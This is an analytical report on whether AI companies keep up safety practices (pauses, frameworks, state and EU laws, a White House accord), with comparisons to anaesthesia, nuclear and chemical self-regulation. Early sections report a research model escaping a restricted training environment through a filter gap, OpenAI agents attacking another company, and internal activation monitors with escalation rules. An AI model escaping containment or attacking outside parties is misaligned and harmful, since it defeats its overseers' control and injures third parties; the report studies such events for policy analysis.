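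OpenAI's new safeguards were expensive. Detectors now inspected a model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. It did not plan to bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

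But the delay was short, and much of OpenAI's work continued. It released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after warning about the model's abilities.

The second pause followed an accident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Afterwards it cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

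In February, OpenAI read an ambiguous passage of its framework in its own favour and released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, it paused when it could not rule out a danger. The threshold at issue in August was higher, but OpenAI had also seen its own agents attack another company in July. It told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to that attack, but conceded that it had made the work more urgent.

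### Did a rival follow?

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. METR's reviewers later found that report's argument weak. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that neither was stopping altogether.

By September both companies wanted the industry to slow down, but neither wanted to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes executives and researchers who wanted governments or rivals to impose the restraint. The Trump administration was unwilling, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United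 States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause may therefore have cost it less, since some chips used for training could serve customers instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Dario Amodei called for slower progress across the industry.

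Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety.

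| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest run stayed on hold | Two weeks | Astra's possible hacking abilities and the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident |

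Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months, a six-week delay would erase almost half its lead. But a delay in starting a model may set a company back by less than six weeks, because staff can work on other models in the meantime. A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

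Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but the evidence is weaker than for the matching pledges on outside evaluators. Almost two months had passed since OpenAI's last pause, and Amodei did not present the delay as a response to it. OpenAI's pauses may still have made the delay easier, because a developer that delays falls less far behind when its closest rival has just lost a similar amount of time. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford the delay more easily than in August.

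None of these companies held back a finished, profitable model for months. This fits the payoff model, which suggests that no firm with a close rival would hold one back alone. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control of the future. They wanted developers to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new threshold before going further. Faisal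 (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that shared standards were meant to keep careful companies from losing ground to faster ones.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2. Pachocki had proposed this measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

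To use a competitor clause honestly, a developer must first know how capable a rival's model is, and a common measure would help. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into different pieces, for example, and the result depends on which text they predict. Perplexity also misses what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. And a company that publishes its perplexity shows its rivals how far ahead it is.

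The larger gap in the proposal is enforcement. OpenAI did not name a first threshold, a timetable or anyone to decide whether a company had passed the test. It wanted the first test to focus on whether people could reliably monitor the model, but did not specify what evidence would be enough. A conditional promise requires a company to have confidence in its rivals, and the proposal gives it little. Amodei's proposal on the same day was more concrete. He wanted a law requiring tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain thresholds without better safeguards.

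### Pressure inside the companies

The August pause was probably worthwhile for OpenAI partly because it helped the company keep staff. Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Some of Anthropic's investors, by contrast, wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), though another investor defended his warnings.

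A dispute at OpenAI in October showed how competition and safety can conflict inside a company. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

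The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company can have good reasons to keep secrets from competitors, but it can also use secrecy to control what an evaluator learns. The dispute came less than a month after Altman promised outside evaluators access like employees have. Staff who can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator are likely to say less, even if OpenAI had a sound reason for these dismissals.

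### Lobbying in California

Companies can also resist a practice by opposing laws that would make them continue it. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had agreed at Seoul in May to publish safety frameworks and two of them already had one.

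In August 2024 OpenAI argued that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should make such rules. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it asked companies to do what they had already promised. That was only partly true, because the bill would also have exposed them to lawsuits and penalties. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement, and after amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

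California's next attempt, SB 53, focused on having developers publish frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared OpenAI from meeting several sets of rules, but it would have given California less control over what companies had to do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and Newsom signed it at the end of that month.

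This lobbying is mixed evidence of competitive resistance. A company worried only about its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all, so OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests it also objected to the direct costs, to liability or to regulation by a single state. By September 2026 its leaders were asking for outside restraint, but Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety law, was sceptical. Curi and colleagues quote a post in which he wrote that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

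### Did resistance come before imitation?

In the usual version of the staged account, resistance comes first and fades as the pioneer succeeds. OpenAI met that kind of resistance with GPT-2 in 2019. Safety frameworks met little early resistance, and eleven companies followed Anthropic within eighteen months. Most of the resistance since then has come from companies that had already adopted the practice. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, resistance came with adoption, because their first frameworks already let them discount a danger that other tools or models also posed.

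This looks more like the order in the abstract of Jacobs and colleagues' 1997 paper, where imitation comes before resistance. In that version, resistance should grow as the practice spreads, but frameworks had stopped spreading about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. During that year, Anthropic's models became more capable, and the company could see that the next safeguards would be much more expensive. Resistance therefore seems to have depended on how soon a company would have to pay for the safeguards it had promised, rather than on how many others had made such promises.

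OpenAI's pauses show that developers did not always retreat when safety practices became more burdensome. OpenAI accepted a delay after its agents harmed another company, its safety staff began to leave and its own tests indicated a serious danger. The failure of existing safeguards seems to have influenced that decision more than the visible success that the staged account relies on.

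## Institutionalisation: does the practice last without enforcement?

A company that has adopted a safety practice can still drop it if the practice becomes more burdensome. According to the staged account, this danger passes once the practice becomes an institution, because people then keep it up out of custom, without enforcement.

### The tax office and marriage

Mother's Service Society distinguishes organisations, which need laws and agencies to keep them going, from institutions, which last without them. Its example of an organisation is the income tax office, which it expects would disappear within a few years without government support. The Society counts marriage as an institution because, it argues, people would still marry if governments withdrew their rules on registration and minimum age.

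Taxation still needs enforcement after thousands of years, so time doesn't explain why it differs from marriage. A couple gets most of the benefit of their own marriage, whereas a taxpayer pays his whole bill and receives a tiny share of what it buys. Some practices may therefore need enforcement permanently, however many people approve of them. The theory assumes that practices outgrow enforcement, and it doesn't explain why taxation never has. Safety practices that mostly protect strangers are closer to taxation than to marriage, so they may also need permanent enforcement.

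The Society's test is to remove the enforcer and see whether the practice continues. A change of leadership at a company is also informative, because a new chief executive may see no reason to keep a predecessor's promises. A rise in the cost of the practice is informative too, because a company can easily keep up almost any practice that costs little.

### From company policy to law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed that September, includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". The legislators complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had wanted policies like its own to become voluntary standards or to inform legislation, and it named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European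 Union's code of practice as results.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
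| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework and reports | A summary of the framework; regulators get the full version |
| Must a company follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes if it signs the code; otherwise it must show compliance another way |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, more for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

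SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. For each new model, it must report on the risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played, and a system card can serve as this report. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

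New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the lawmakers replaced much of their text with California's. Because New York already had its own wording, this is clearer evidence of imitation than most of the evidence from companies. New York kept some differences, including a 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident and a power for the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules.

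The European code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it covers duties that the AI Act makes binding. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to prove this some other way. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one for abilities that current models lack, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

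Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta had published its own safety framework months earlier, so it was not rejecting frameworks in general. Mistral signed although it had missed the Seoul deadline, perhaps because a French company cannot avoid European law.

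The American penalties are small. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The European maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue is $300 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to stop a company from skipping a test that would delay a launch by a month, though the lawsuit and the publicity might.

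### What the laws left to the companies

METR found nine elements that the early safety frameworks shared. Comparing these with the topics that SB 53 requires a framework to address shows how much of company practice California adopted.

| Common element of company frameworks | What SB 53 asks a company to describe |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | How it defines and assesses them |
| Safeguards on the model's use | How it applies them |
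| Security for the model's weights | Its protection of unreleased weights |
| Conditions for halting release | Only how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides on release |
| Conditions for halting development | Nothing |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | Nothing |
| When and how often to test | Only how it decides that a changed model needs a new report |
| Internal or outside oversight | Its internal governance and its use of third parties |
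| A process for updating the policy | When and how it updates the framework |

The two elements that California left out altogether were also the two least common in the nine newer frameworks in December 2025. Legislators required what most companies already wrote, but not the promises that many had avoided. They also added topics such as how a company responds to incidents and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

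Even for the topics it covers, SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them. It doesn't set thresholds, require specific safeguards or define a level of risk at which a company must stop. A company could therefore set its own thresholds very high and comply fully while doing little.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one version would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own frameworks, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained. The final law does not require these audits. According to another official analysis, for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential.

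Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without audits, the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers only if their job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents and they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Reports to an outside evaluator such as METR aren't protected. The first official anonymized summaries of incidents and staff reports are due in 2027, so outsiders have little evidence yet of how well this works.

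### Two documents at each company

Once the law required companies to follow their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would still reflect its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

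OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe, while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. In the new document, OpenAI credits METR, not Anthropic, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. The document's category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, shows how law can shape a framework's contents, since this is one of the European code's four main risks. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and has not defined tiers for it, though it has for the others.

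The document's wording is cautious. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views, and its legal department oversees changes to the text. The one firm rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce them enough. California's Attorney General could presumably enforce this rule, but he would first have to show that the risk was unacceptable, which OpenAI decides by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The document has no similar rule for stopping training.

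OpenAI's pause in August 2026 suggests that its voluntary Preparedness Framework matters more than its compliance framework. The threshold that led to the pause came from the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had followed only its compliance framework, it could have kept training and withheld the model from customers.

The law also covers the voluntary documents to some extent. SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it would probably be breaking the law, but it could still rewrite or withdraw the policy at any time.

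A newcomer no longer needs to work out what a framework should contain. METR (2025) has released a template with sample wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the European code and partly on the common elements of existing policies. Adopting a framework therefore takes less work, but a polished one is weaker evidence than it was in 2023 that anyone at the company has thought hard about the risks.

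### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

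The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta had refused a European code backed by fines, yet it helped to write this American one, which carries no fines. That may show that Meta prefers promises it can't be punished for breaking, although it also had more specific objections to the European text.

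Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The text itself allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

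| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to check that its models are safe | End of 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

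The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Anthropic and OpenAI already worked with outside evaluators, so the other four companies probably have more to do to meet its terms. For xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's experts had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, even the first line of the table would be a change. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter, so officials are now in place to ask about missed deadlines. But the promises remain voluntary, and a later president could lose interest in them.

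### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these promises with legal duties, but it has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

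| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify companies' safety, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, models must meet official standards, and the regulator can limit how fast abilities grow |

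Unlike SB 53, all three would let somebody outside the company stop a release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making a pause compulsory. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Zhang and colleagues note that generally only an act of Congress can override such laws. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to override them unless it passed a law at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal.

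### A floor under the practice, or a substitute for it?

Supporters of these laws can argue that competition makes some safety practices too expensive for a company to keep up alone. Anthropic made this case when it published its compliance framework, writing that the law would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. A legal minimum also gives customs time to form. Companies hire people to write the reports, those people learn from one another and change jobs, and after ten years it may seem strange to release a model without a report. On this view, legal enforcement is a step towards a practice that lasts without it.

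Two months after Anthropic wrote this, it dropped its implied promise to pause. It did so openly, but it could do so only because the promise was in the voluntary policy. The law protects the promises a company puts in its compliance framework, so a company that expects a promise to become hard to keep has a good reason to leave it out.

Opponents can build on this by arguing that if breaking a promise is illegal and not making one carries no penalty, lawyers will advise their companies to promise less. Companies would then keep the yearly review and the published reasons for each change, but their commitments would become weaker. SB 53 does require companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". That requirement would push standards up if the best companies improved, but it would let standards fall if the leading companies weakened their policies together.

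The first year partly supports both sides. The compliance frameworks are as cautious as the opponents would expect, but the voluntary ones have not declined. OpenAI extended its safeguards to more of the training process after SB 53 came into force, and Anthropic introduced risk reports in the same policy that dropped the pause. The law has made companies publish a framework and a report with each model. It has done much less to secure the demanding promises that made frameworks worth publishing. Those promises still depend on each company's judgement and on pressure from its staff, its rivals and the public.

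### Which practices would survive?

Very few safety practices have been through a change of leadership. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all have the same leaders as when they published their frameworks, so nobody knows whether the frameworks would last under new leaders. Model cards have survived a similar change. In 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on them, and it continued to publish them.

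Companies also faced little enforcement between February and August 2025. The Seoul deadline had passed, the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, and the European duties had not yet begun. None of the twelve companies withdrew its framework in those six months, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the most expensive measure its policy had yet required. But six months is short, and companies could see that laws were coming. OpenAI also added its competitor clause during this period.

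| Practice | Evidence that it lasts | Evidence that it doesn't | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation with each new model | Companies published it for years without a law, and Google continued after its inventor left | xAI skipped it for Grok 4, and some companies now disclose less | Nearest to an institution |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Leading companies ran them before any law and kept doing so as the tests became harder | Several developers do little testing | A custom at a few companies |
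| Publishing a safety framework | Twelve companies kept theirs through 2025 | Most published only when governments asked, and eight Seoul signatories did not | An organisation |
| Stopping when safeguards are not ready | OpenAI paused twice in 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise, and neither state law requires a pause | Neither |
| Regular risk reports | Anthropic publishes them voluntarily | No rival had a comparable practice by March 2026 | The pioneer's own habit |
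| Evaluators inside the company | Two rivals started within months | Nobody has yet had to keep them on after a damaging report | Too new to judge |

Documentation and evaluations probably last best without enforcement because they also help a company sell its models. A promise to stop doesn't help sales, and if the comparison with taxes is right, it will need an enforcer for as long as companies compete, so it would be a mistake to wait for custom to replace enforcement.

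Congress could provide a clearer test by overriding California's law without replacing it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably keep their voluntary frameworks, which are older than the law, and drop the compliance versions. A company that wrote its first framework only because California required one would have much less reason to keep it.

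## How safety practices spread among rival firms in other industries

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, too recently to show whether the practice works or lasts. Anaesthetists, nuclear power companies, chemical manufacturers and carmakers adopted new safety practices decades ago, and researchers have measured some of the results. These industries differed in whether the firms shared a reputation, whether adopters benefited from the practice itself, whether inspectors could punish those who ignored it, and whether a disaster came first.

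### Anaesthesia and the cost of lawsuits

Into the 1980s, some American anaesthetists left unconscious patients on a ventilator while they took a break. Others looked up from a crossword about every five minutes. If a breathing tube came loose, the patient could suffer brain damage before anyone noticed.

Injured patients and their families sued. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). John Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's response, compulsory standards for monitoring patients during operations, which included measuring blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.

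Harvard adopted the standards in March 1985 and published them in 1986. It was barely the pioneer, since Arizona's society of anaesthetists had issued guidelines a month before Harvard's adoption. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), records the earlier guidelines. But Arizona only recommended its measures and let anaesthetists choose two of three kinds of monitoring.

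The Harvard doctors expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) easily adopted similar national standards. Most of its members already did much of what the standards required. Eichhorn was also secretary of the ASA committee and had brought it Harvard's text before publication, so the practice spread more through the profession than through hospitals copying their rivals.

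The ASA put pressure on the remaining laggards by calling its document "standards of care" instead of guidelines. An anaesthetist who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring such standards was certain to lose in court. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, found that American anaesthetists had adopted the standards almost universally.

Insurance premiums fell too late to explain why the practice began. Harvard's premiums for anaesthetists dropped by 33% in 1989 alone and by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Harvard had acted because of the high cost of claims, and the lower premiums then gave people a financial reason to continue the practice. By 1990 the ASA's leaders were telling members that following the standards might help them negotiate lower premiums.

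A review of Harvard's cases found that catastrophic accidents fell more than fivefold, to almost none. Nobody ran a controlled trial, because it would have meant leaving some patients unmonitored. Eichhorn treats the falling premiums as evidence that the standards worked, since insurers would not lower premiums without a reason. That is a fair argument, but he is judging his own work, and the pulse oximeter, a sensor that measures oxygen in the blood, was spreading in the same years. Oximeters were too scarce in 1986 for the ASA to require them. In a 1987 APSF report, a past president of the society predicted that there would be enough for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988. The ASA made them compulsory in 1989. Hospitals were evidently buying oximeters before they had to, so the standards may explain only part of the fall in accidents.

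### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and two months later, in December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Firms that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" created INPO together, rather than copying one company that had gone first.

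Rees explains why they did so in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. The public and the government would not tolerate another accident, and they would not care much which company had caused it. An accident at the worst-run plant could therefore threaten the future of even the best-run one, so each company had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation".

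The fullest description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two on the report.

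INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out all the grades. About 40% of sites got a 1. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain himself on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for plants with good grades. It required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left.

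INPO still had to overcome resistance, as at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job, and the company's replies did not satisfy them. Their concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to close. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan to reopen it, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The resistance came from complacent managers and had little to do with rivals. It ended because they were threatened with losing their plant and their jobs, whereas in the staged account the success of other plants should have won them over.

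The National Commission reports that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level and that emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It credits INPO with part of the improvement. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, since the NRC was inspecting the same plants and could close them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has sometimes accused both bodies of lax inspections and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

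### Responsible Care and the chemical companies

The chemical industry had a far deadlier disaster in 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another.

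Every member of the association had to join the programme, which listed more than 100 management practices. One was to keep reducing waste and emissions, but each company decided by how much. Companies also graded their own progress, and the association expelled no members, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the reports on toxic chemical emissions that American factories had to file with the government each year, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. They then judged how dirty each plant was by comparing its emissions with an estimate of what a plant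 of its size and line of business would normally emit.

The members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. In a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms could affect that result, because it depended only on those that changed status in the 1990s, and membership rose only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster than other firms.

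Any such comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to join. Perhaps the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, in which case they would have lagged anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger set of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. That pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. The method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread between a company's plants.

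They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier version of the paper found a smaller increase, and only in some of its calculations. But neither version found an average improvement, nor did King and Lenox.

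King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a firm worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Outsiders who can't tell clean firms from dirty ones stop pressuring the dirty ones. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it took care.

The same programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%, which implies a drop from about 4.3 to 1.3. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, but even that saved an estimated $180 million a year. The programme probably did better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This matches the payoff model for AI companies, in which firms readily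 adopt practices that benefit themselves.

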